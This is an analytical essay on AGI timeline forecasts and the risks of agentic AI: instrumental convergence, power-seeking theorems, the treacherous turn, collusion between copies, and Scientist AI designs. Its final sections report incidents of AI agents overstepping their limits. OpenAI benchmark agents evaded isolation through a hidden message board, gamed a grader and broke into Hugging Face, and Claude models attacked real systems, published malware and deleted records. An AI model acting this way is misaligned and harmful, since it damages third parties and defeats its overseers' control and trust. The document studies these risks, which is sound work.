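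The phrase "current AI approaches" is ambiguous. Suppose a respondent thought that larger models would never be enough, but that an agent with a notes file and plenty of reinforcement learning would be. She might answer "unlikely" if she took the phrase to mean larger language models, or "likely" if she counted agents, which companies were already selling by then.

Journalists have also interpreted the question differently. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presents it as a question about scaling up large language models. *Beyond big models*, an IBM article by Brodsky, concludes that most respondents think deep learning alone won't lead to AGI. That is a much broader claim, since today's agents also run on deep learning. The panel's report lists the inability to learn continuously and the lack of memory for events among the weaknesses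 of current systems, so the panel probably didn't consider memory part of the current approach, but nobody knows whether the respondents did. The 76% is therefore good evidence that researchers rejected strict scaling, but little evidence of what they thought about the broad version.

The number of people behind the 76% is also unclear. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. Live Science treats the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents, which would be 361 people. If as few people answered the AGI questions as the robotics ones, the 76% would be about 112 people, and those who answered may have been the people with the strongest views.

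The panel finished its work in spring 2025, when the longest AI time horizon was about an hour. Some respondents have presumably changed their minds since.

### Asking about continual learning directly

Surveys rarely ask about continual learning itself. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a forum post from mid-2026, reports one that did. Only nine AI safety researchers took part, and not all of them answered every question. The post describes the survey as fairly low-effort.

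Five of the seven survey respondents who answered put the chance that continual-learning agents would be widespread within three years below 50%, and three put it below 30%. But four out of six thought the first transformative AI would more likely than not be a continual learner. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that can do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind more than half of all wages. On each forecasting question, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

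The definition of continual learning also caused trouble. It required "online, persistent updates during deployment", and respondents objected in two comments that this seemed to exclude a model that writes skills for itself. Another respondent suggested that continual learning might be closer than the authors imagined, because agents inside AI companies may already share a lot through code and skill files. One respondent gave a 40% chance but would have said 65% if the question had been about working prototypes instead of widespread use.

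### When AI will outperform professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. It includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April 20 to May 11. For this survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that

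- outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, although medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

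This definition avoids the ambiguity in the AAAI question because it applies however the system works. For the same reason, the answers can't show whether the panel expects scaling or a new method of learning to produce such a system.

The question asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when it first exists. Someone who expected AGI in 2040 might allow several more years for the rest of the panel to agree that it had arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised its account of an earlier question with a similar design. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had mistakenly described predictions of the panel's judgment as ordinary probabilities.

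Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive can differ by decades depending on how it is defined. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Even with the same definition, framing the question differently can shift the forecast by 10 to 15 years.

### How earlier forecasts fared

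A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. The median answer was around 2054. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI helped produce a machine-verified proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, 28 years before the median forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the LEAP panel came closer in 2025, when its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040.

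Benjamin Todd, an AI writer and LEAP panel member, compared many such predictions, including his own mistakes, with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

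Recent forecasts have had the same problem. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that the longest METR time horizon at an 80% success rate would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

But most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. They have underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, but predicted the timing of its economic effects fairly accurately. The 2050 forecast is about ability and cost, not adoption, so their record on abilities is more relevant to it. That record makes 2050 look too late, though success at mathematics may be a poor guide to success in every office job.

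*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that most of the forecasters it tracks moved their expected dates for AGI later during 2025, then earlier in the first four months of 2026. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, moved its dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

### Individual forecasts, including two now due

These predictions concern agents and continual learning more directly.

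| Forecaster | Date | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, Anthropic researchers | First half of 2025 | Agents can do a person's taxes by the end of 2026 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | Even odds that AI can do his small business's taxes by 2028 and learn any white-collar job as quickly as a person by 2032 |
| Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI | October 2025 | About a decade to fix agents' weaknesses, including the lack of continual learning |
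| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | Five to 20 years until AI can learn as well as a person |
| Sholto Douglas | December 2025 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Skills and context solve continual learning well enough, and this is clear within the year |

The tax forecast by Douglas and Bricken is due at the end of December 2026. As Patel describes it, a user says "Go do my taxes" and the agent searches emails and orders, asks people for missing invoices, decides which purchases were business expenses, checks the doubtful ones with the user and files the return. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra can draft a tax return from a W-2, the form on which an American employer reports a worker's pay. That task is much easier because somebody has already collected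 the numbers. Astra also failed to complete most of ShellBench's errands three times out of three, so the forecast probably won't come true on time.

Patel bet against it, partly because computer use is hard to train. His own version for 2028 requires an agent to match a week's work by a competent manager, which now looks quite achievable. In June 2026 he still found progress on computer use strangely slow, but wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that computer use "may soon be solved". He still thought that models have to incorporate what they learn during use into their weights.

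Douglas's prediction about continual learning is harder to judge because he didn't define "satisfying". If it requires weights that keep learning after release, he was almost certainly wrong, since no leading lab is known to offer such a model. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), an August review, says there is no complete theory of continual learning for systems that combine models with memory and tools, and still ranks it as the first priority on the path to AGI. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a record of a May investor meeting in which the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, apparently called continual learning central to the company's research. DeepSeek has not confirmed the record.

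If notes count, Douglas and Mowshowitz have a better case. Claude Opus 5.5 clearly improved at Earthborne Rangers with practice, which no model had done in July. But one board game does not make it "clear" that notes will be enough, especially since agents in other tests saved the wrong things.

Sutskever's range runs from late 2030 to 2045, so nobody can check it soon. It is wide enough to include both Patel's date and Karpathy's.

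### Claims that AGI has arrived

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He had once expected it to come in one big moment and now thinks it has come in bits and pieces (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*).

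The work-based definition in OpenAI's Charter is less fuzzy. Astra falls well short of it, since Astra passed only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Astra is even further from meeting LEAP's definition, which covers every non-physical occupation.

ARC Prize also declined to call Astra AGI, although Astra scored almost perfectly on its games. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. But it did call Astra a step change in ability.

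Brockman and ARC Prize largely agree about what Astra can do but disagree about what to call it. As a company president, Brockman has an obvious interest in the more impressive name.

### How a view on scaling enters a forecast

A simple example shows how much the dispute over scaling should affect a forecast. The numbers are purely illustrative. Let s be the chance that scaling is enough, and suppose that if it is, it delivers advanced AI by 2032 with probability 80%. If it isn't, someone has to make a breakthrough, which has a chance r of happening in each of the next six years. The total probability is

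P = 0.8s + (1 − s)(1 − (1 − r)<sup>6</sup>)

If s is 40%, the scaling path contributes 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. If r is 10%, the chance of at least one breakthrough in six years is 47%, so the other path contributes 0.6 × 0.47, or 28%. The total is about 60%. If r is 2%, the six-year chance falls to 11% and the total to about 39%.

| Chance that scaling is enough | Breakthrough chance 2% a year | Breakthrough chance 10% a year |
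|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 40% | 39% | 60% |
| 70% | 59% | 70% |

If the chance of a breakthrough is 10% a year, a sceptic who gives scaling a 10% chance and an enthusiast who gives it 70% end up only 20 points apart in their overall forecasts. Two people who both give scaling a 40% chance but disagree about breakthroughs can be 21 points apart. At about 24% a year, the two paths would be equally likely to lead to advanced AI, and a person's opinion of scaling wouldn't affect their overall forecast. But the dispute over scaling matters a great deal if breakthroughs are rare.

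The rate may not stay constant either. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up AI research, which is partly why he gave even odds by the end of 2028, while Patel said 2032. If the yearly chance were 2% for three years and 20% for the next three, the chance over all six years would be about 52%. The example also leaves out the time needed to turn a breakthrough into a product.

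Expert opinion gives only loose guidance on these numbers. The 24% in the AAAI result is a share of respondents, not the probability that scaling will succeed. If everyone who answered "unlikely" meant 30% and everyone else meant 70%, the average would be about 40%, as in the example. For the breakthrough rate, the closest thing to a survey is the one with seven answers. A 30% chance over three years is about 11% a year, and three of the seven gave less than that for widespread agents.

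Surveys show that informed people disagree, so confidence in any one date is hard to justify. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. The forecasting record also gives a reason to expect AI abilities to arrive sooner than the median expert predicts. It can't show which path will produce them, because hardly any of the forecasts checked so far were about the path.

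## Why agency might create its own routes to catastrophe

How advanced AI arrives may matter as much for safety as when it arrives. A chatbot does nothing between questions, and its bad advice usually does no harm until a person follows it. An agent may spend weeks pursuing a goal with access to a company's computers. For almost two decades, some researchers have argued that a sufficiently capable agent would be dangerous whatever its goal was.

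### Why different goals lead to the same subgoals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, disputes the idea that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. He argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", such as improving themselves, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. Researchers now call the general idea instrumental convergence, because agents with quite different final goals converge on the same instrumental goals (goals that are useful for achieving something else). The argument runs roughly as follows:

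1. An agent has a goal that takes time to achieve.
2. It can work on the goal only while it keeps running and nobody changes the goal.
3. Money, computing power and access to other systems help with almost any goal.
4. So the plans most likely to succeed will often include avoiding shutdown, protecting the goal and gaining resources, even though nobody asked for these.
5. People who try to stop or correct the agent are then obstacles, and a capable enough agent may be able to deceive or overpower them.

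None of this requires malice or feelings. A chess program protects its queen only because keeping it makes a win more likely.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an agent weaker than people would do best to hide its goal and cooperate until it was strong enough to win a conflict with them, a scenario known as the treacherous turn. People could make a deal with such an agent, but it would probably last only while neither side was sure of winning. Bengio and colleagues compare advanced agents to an invasive species, because developers design them to do the things that people do.

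Choosing a better goal might not solve the problem. A developer may describe the goal badly, so that the agent satisfies the wording but not the intention. An agent may also learn a goal that happens to produce good behavior in every test but not afterwards. Or it may learn to take control of the mechanism that gives out rewards, and would then have a reason to stop anyone from taking control back.

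### Three outcomes against one

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. A toy case with four outcomes shows the idea. If the agent lets someone switch it off, outcome A follows. If it stays on, it can choose between B, C and D. Nobody has said what the agent values, so suppose that the value of each outcome is a random draw from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest value, so A is best one time in four and staying on is best three times in four. With n outcomes available to an agent that stays on,

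P(staying on is best) = n / (n + 1)

An agent with 99 such outcomes would do best to stay on 99% of the time.

The result comes from counting arrangements and doesn't depend on chance. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. Six give A the highest value, and the other 18 favor staying on. Turner and colleagues count rearrangements this way, so when they write that "most" reward functions favor an action, they mean that most rearrangements of any given set of values favor it.

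Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the average value of the best outcome an agent can get. If the values of outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that accepts shutdown gets 0.5 on average, while an agent that can choose the best of three outcomes gets 0.75. They prove that when an agent can't leave the shutdown state and staying on gives it a larger number of lasting outcomes to choose from, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

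That version of the result applies to agents that maximize average reward over the long run. If an agent instead cares only about its next step, and each choice leads first to a single intermediate state, it is comparing one random value with another, so staying on is best only half the time. The case for worrying about agents therefore depends partly on their caring about reward over long time spans.

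### Do trained models have goals like this?

Turner and colleagues' theorems concern optimal policies, the strategies that earn the highest possible reward. Trained models rarely behave optimally outside simple games. The theorems also require a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, but in most real tasks the agent can't observe a great deal of its environment. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they didn't prove this.

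The way they count is also open to question, because developers don't pick rewards at random. A developer could reward an agent for accepting shutdown. In the toy case, suppose the developer fixes the value of A at 0.9 while the others remain random values between 0 and 1. Accepting shutdown is then best whenever the other three values are all below 0.9, which happens 73% of the time (0.9³). But if the agent has 20 other outcomes, accepting shutdown is best only 12% of the time. A reward large enough to make a weak agent accept shutdown may therefore be too small for an agent with more options.

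Some critics reject the premise that AI systems want things. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether people should reason about AI as if it had preferences. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning do not seek rewards. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the model's weights, and the finished model may never represent it. Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) adds that people's intuitions about intelligence come from animals and other people, all of which evolved.

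*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the book's own website, argues the opposite. It says that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven and behave more like an agent, whether or not developers want a docile tool.

Today's agents get inconsistent results on ShellBench's errands, so they don't look like single-minded maximizers. But the argument doesn't require a model to have a lifelong ambition. An agent that works on one project for eight days has to keep to one goal for eight days, and the harness can supply that goal by giving the model the same instructions and notes at every step. A model with no stable goals of its own could then behave quite consistently. This also makes today's agents easier to correct, since people can read and change those instructions.

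### Four properties and the routes they open

Agency is a matter of degree, and *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that increase it. A system is more agentic when it needs fewer instructions on how to reach a goal, affects the world with less human intervention, acts as if pursuing a measurable objective, and makes interdependent decisions over a long period. By this standard, a factory robot can work for months without human help and still not be an agent, because it does only what its designers intended inside one building.

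*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest of five levels, the software only displays the model's output. At each successive level, the model gains a new ability, first choosing between paths in a program, then choosing tools, then deciding whether to continue, and finally writing and running new code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks grow with each level and that nobody should build agents able to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Programming agents already write and run code routinely, so whether they cross this line depends on how well their sandboxes confine them.

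**Action without review** lets a mistake take effect before anyone has read it. When the static model suggested a wrong fix for the online shop's tax bug, the fix sat in a chat window until the programmer tried it. An agent with permission to publish its own changes could charge thousands of customers the wrong tax before she arrived at work. Mitchell and colleagues also describe hijacking, in which an outsider's instructions make an agent send that outsider confidential data. A static model that read the same instructions could write the message but couldn't send it.

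**Persistence across sessions** lets an agent continue a project after a session ends. Suppose an agent notes that a security check delays its work and that another account avoids the check. It starts the next session with this note and has little reason to question it, so one bad decision becomes a standing procedure. An intruder could also plant such a note. A lasting goal also gives an agent a reason to influence people gradually. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that recommendation systems trained for long-term results have an incentive to change what users like, since users with more predictable tastes are easier to satisfy.

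**Coordination between copies** allows plans that no single session could carry out. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI can run many copies of itself and pass information between them far faster than people can talk. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if effective compute grows tenfold a year for a decade, developers could run ten billion instances for every one they can run now. Before OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they had been using an unsanctioned message board.

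Copies also make poor supervisors of each other. Suppose ten different systems check a plan, and each has an independent 50% chance of noticing that it is dangerous. The chance that all ten miss the danger is about 0.1%. If the ten are copies that either all notice the danger or all miss it, the chance is 50%. Drexler thinks people can prevent collusion fairly easily by using many different systems, giving each only the information it needs, and wiping its memory between problems. Companies often run many copies of one model with shared files instead, because this is cheaper and more useful.

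**Learning after release** could make safety tests go out of date. Testers examine a static model once, and people then use those same weights. If the weights change every night, the test results describe an earlier version of the model. Suppose each nightly update has a one in 1,000 chance of introducing a dangerous habit. Over a year, the chance of at least one such habit is 1 − 0.999<sup>365</sup>, or about 31%. The company would have to keep repeating its tests.

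Notes cause a milder version of this problem today. Claude Opus 5.5 improved at Earthborne Rangers without any change to its weights, so testing the model with an empty notes file may not show what it will do with a full one.

Some of these routes lead to disaster gradually. Chan and colleagues also worry about harms that build up through many small decisions, and mention evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They fear that as people hand more decisions to agents, they could lose the ability to govern themselves collectively. This could happen even if no agent resisted shutdown, because people might by then be too dependent on agents to switch them off.

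### An AI with no stake in the outcome

In a 2025 paper, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent but have no agency. It would combine a world model, which generates theories that explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it to help with scientific research, to check actions that AI agents propose, and to study how to build more powerful systems safely.

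A chatbot with fixed weights is not a Scientist AI and can have goals that nobody specified, although it has few ways to act on them. Training on human text may have taught it to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and rewards for answers that people liked may have taught it to please or manipulate them.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal safety argument for the part that makes predictions. The work comes from LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. Their design works in three stages:

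1. Software labels the training data so that "someone claimed X" is distinct from "X is true". The predictor then treats a person's desires or lies as facts to explain rather than as examples to copy.
2. Training moves the predictor towards the probabilities that the fixed data support. It never rewards or penalizes a prediction for what happens after people use it, a property called consequence invariance.
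3. A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the harm from releasing each answer, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

The guardrail withholds an answer when

log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) > α

where α is a threshold that people choose. If releasing an answer would raise the odds of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the difference is ln 10, or about 2.3.

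According to the main theorem, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor under the stated assumptions. To get a harmful plan past the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If a plan required 20 particular underestimates, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. But if one hidden goal caused all 20, the chance would be that of the goal arising. The safety argument therefore depends on training not favoring such a goal, which consequence invariance is meant to ensure.

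This argument is promising, but it isn't a working system. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling software must do but don't provide an algorithm for it. They define safety relative to what the data support, so the guardrail could approve something disastrous if the data gave no hint of the danger. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor, and proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

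Bengio and colleagues expect agents to become more dangerous with more compute, because it makes their plans more effective. If the Scientist AI design works, they expect it to become safer with more compute, because its training objective has a single best solution and more compute brings the predictor closer to it. The design would also make it much harder to let an AI learn on the job. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn for years from the effects of their actions, but the design's consequence invariance forbids this feedback.

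### Putting a predictor in a loop

Bengio and colleagues concede that anyone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. A user could ask it which action would best achieve some goal, carry out the action, report what happened and ask again. A short program could do the same without the user, just as a harness turns a static model into an agent. Bengio and colleagues would rely on guardrails, security and the law to prevent this, so the safety of a Scientist AI would depend partly on who had access to it.

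The question of whether people would turn a useful predictor into an agent is older than language models. Holden Karnofsky suggested in the early 2010s that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it, leaving the driver free to ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky called the first kind a tool, and thought developers could easily build a system that calculates without acting.

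Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to doubt that this arrangement would last. First, people slow a process down. Suppose a model takes nine minutes to do a job and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person saves only a tenth of the time. But if a better model does the job in 5.4 seconds, 100 times as fast, removing the person makes the whole process about 12 times faster. So the faster the model gets, the stronger the company's reason to drop the review. Second, reviewers may add less as the model improves. In chess tournaments that paired people with computers, the human players at first improved on the computers' moves, but by about 2007 they were mostly introducing errors.

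Second, Gwern argues that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more than one that takes whatever people give it. An agent can also choose not to act, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool.

Gwern's first reason has held up well, since companies now sell agents for programming, research and office work. The second has some support from the ARC-AGI-3 games, where the same model scored higher with a log it could search and code it could run. But much of an agent's ability comes from the model inside it, which learned mostly from text it had no part in choosing. And although Gwern's argument explains why companies would build agents, it doesn't show that they would have to give them unlimited permissions. A company can let an agent work unsupervised in a copy of its database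 and still require a person's approval before anything touches the real one.

Even an honest tool might recommend that it be given agency. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal should make good use of everything the user has, including the AI. A user who asks for the best way to run a business may therefore get a plan that puts the AI in charge.

Scaling might also increase agency without anyone planning it. Chan and colleagues note that large language models learned to reason step by step and to simulate people without developers building in either ability. They predicted in 2023 that larger models trained in the usual way would become appreciably more agentic. A developer who relies on scaling alone therefore can't assume the result will remain a passive predictor.

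### Services with a limited job

Drexler describes something between a passive predictor and a general agent. He expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each of which could be extremely intelligent but would have a task of limited scope and duration. Some would design new services, so the collection could do anything a general agent could.

Drexler's favorite example is machine translation. However much a translation system knows about the world, its only goal is to translate the current sentence. Acquiring more computers or preventing its own shutdown next week wouldn't improve that translation, and training could penalize such behavior as a waste of resources. The argument for instrumental convergence applies to goals about the future, and he argues that most useful tasks don't require such goals.

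Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the whole planet into computers. Nothing like this happened when AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026. That is only weak evidence against his concern, because no current system could have carried out such a plan, but it fits Drexler's point that answering an ambitious question doesn't require an unlimited goal.

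Drexler's argument is weaker for the long jobs that companies now give to agents. A translation takes a few seconds, so a system gains nothing by preventing an interruption. An agent that is six days into an eight-day project could lose a great deal if someone stopped it, and extra computing power or permissions might help it finish. Because the task has an end point, the agent has no reason to seek permanent control of the world, but it may have a reason to get around a restriction during the project.

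Drexler doubts that competition will push companies to hand over strategic decisions, because people can guide a fast process without approving every step. Gwern's stopwatch argument applies more to small decisions, which are the ones companies are now delegating. Drexler also admits that AI services would bring plenty of risks. They could help bad actors, make dangerous agents easier to build, and supply addictive products.

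### What can go wrong without an agent

A static model can contribute to a catastrophe if a person supplies the missing agency. Someone planning an attack could ask it for technical help, carry out the steps, keep notes and return with questions when something failed. The model would need no goals or memory, because the attacker would have both. Fixed weights don't protect against this, and a perfectly honest predictor could make it worse by giving the attacker better answers.

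Persuasion also requires only text. Sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can harm vulnerable people by confirming dangerous beliefs. A model that gives similar advice to millions of people could influence an election without anyone intending it, because people act on its prediction of the result. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI make some predictions as if the AI itself didn't exist.

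Having people check a system's plans is an imperfect safeguard. A plan may omit a serious drawback or make it look appealing, and people check less carefully once they trust the system. Gwern observes that drivers who follow a navigation app have in effect become part of it. The app doesn't control any cars, but it can still send heavy traffic down a quiet street.

Static models may also make later agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that models good at planning don't threaten humanity directly, but would give later agents a ready-made source of plans. It suggests building agents sooner and slowing work on planning models, so that the first influential agents have less to draw on. That would be a strange strategy now, because companies already run agents on their best models.

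### New dangers or larger ones

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish between risks that come from the underlying model at every level of autonomy and risks that grow as autonomy increases. Inaccuracy belongs to both groups. The same kind of error that makes a chatbot say something false can make an agent choose the wrong tool, and the agent's later steps then build on the mistake. Most dangers of agency are, like this one, larger versions of existing dangers.

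| Property | Danger with a static model | Danger with the property added |
|---|---|---|
| Action without review | A person follows bad advice | The action happens before a person sees it |
| Persistence | A person keeps a harmful project going | The project continues after the person leaves |
| Coordination between copies | Many users get the same bad advice | Copies share out the steps of one plan |
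| Learning after release | Testers miss a fault | A fault develops after the tests |

One new danger is a fault that develops after testing, which no amount of care before release could have found. The other is resistance to correction. If a static model turns out to be harmful, the company can withdraw it, and the model could hinder the withdrawal only through people, perhaps by having persuaded users or the company of its value. An agent that can copy files, obtain passwords and leave instructions for later sessions could in principle work against the withdrawal directly.

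To resist interruption in this way, an agent needs a goal that lasts long enough for interruption to matter, the skill to notice that interruption is coming, and the access to act against it. Omohundro's argument is mainly about the goal, while scaling improves the skill and companies grant the access. A developer can therefore reduce the danger without giving up agents, for example by limiting an agent to short plans, narrow permissions or one area of expertise, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. Each limit also makes the agent less useful, so competition will pressure developers to relax all of them.

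## What tests and incidents show about agent risk

An agent that loses track of its goal after a few hours can't resist correction for the sake of that goal. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. The researchers exposed agents to competing goals, or had them temporarily pursue a different goal as a means to the main one, and compared their behavior with a neutral baseline over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents, which used models from spring 2025 or earlier, tended to drift more when the task was long, required them to adapt and put pressure on the goal. As the context grew longer, they also seemed to repeat patterns in the earlier text more.

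*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models, which had to maximize profits for a hedge fund in a simulated stock market. The models kept to this goal well, even under pressure. But when the researchers started them off with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, the models often drifted too and failed to correct themselves.

Inherited drift is a risk for any agent that works from notes. A company that upgrades the model behind an agent will probably keep the agent's files, so the new model could pick up the old one's unwanted behavior.

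Drift also gives people some protection, because an agent that can't keep to a goal can't carry out a deceptive plan over several weeks. The newer models seem better at keeping to a goal, which reduces that protection, but neither experiment shows an agent resisting anyone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a target program using one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers events up to July 13. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared software repository, and they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face and got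 into its servers and some private records.

The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the specified flaw is useless against 30% to 40% of the targets, so an agent assigned one of those targets could pass only by cheating. The agents soon worked out how to generate correct flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected a grader to check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for information about the grader. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 had expressed interest in the grader. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't running any such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

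Part of this fits the argument for instrumental convergence. Of the same 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, which would be useful for almost any task. By the same argument, agents should protect their own ability to continue, but some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts so that the others could learn from the results. One agent told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they volunteered.

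The attack required tools and considerable hacking skill, but communication made it much larger. One agent found working credentials, another reproduced an exploit and posted it, and others took on separate parts of the job. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. METR thinks the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. METR based this judgment on reading the records and did not run the same agents without the board for comparison.

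Persistence mattered too, because the board worked as a memory that outlasted individual agents. The agent that started it handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, who went on to direct hundreds of others. Some agents also stored copies of their notes there in case their workspaces reset. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board on July 6, when it replaced the repository after a security problem. That removed what the earlier agents had learned, but new agents built another board within two days.

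Nobody at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face. The agents chose it as a target and acted on that choice, although many noted in their reasoning that it was outside the task. A static model could have explained how to attack a website, and might even have suggested Hugging Face, but somebody would then have had to agree to the plan and carry it out.

The models differed from those customers typically use. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model OpenAI describes as "highly persistent" and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity safeguards off. METR's counts are also approximate. The investigators had six days on site and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. It made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice.

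### Claude on the open internet

An agent can do harm without communicating with other agents. Anthropic found four cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but someone had set up the exercises incorrectly and left it on. In each run, a single copy of Claude worked for 10 to 34 hours.

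In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it could see was a simulation. Anthropic tested this by showing fresh copies of the same model the results Mythos 5 had received during the exercise, one at a time and without the earlier history. The fresh copies were much more likely to take the results as evidence of a real system, so the model judged the evidence better without its own history. This resembles inherited drift, in which a stronger model builds on a bad record instead of questioning it. Anthropic's explanation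 is that Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. The two explanations are compatible, since a long history of work on a task gives a model plenty of material to justify finishing it.

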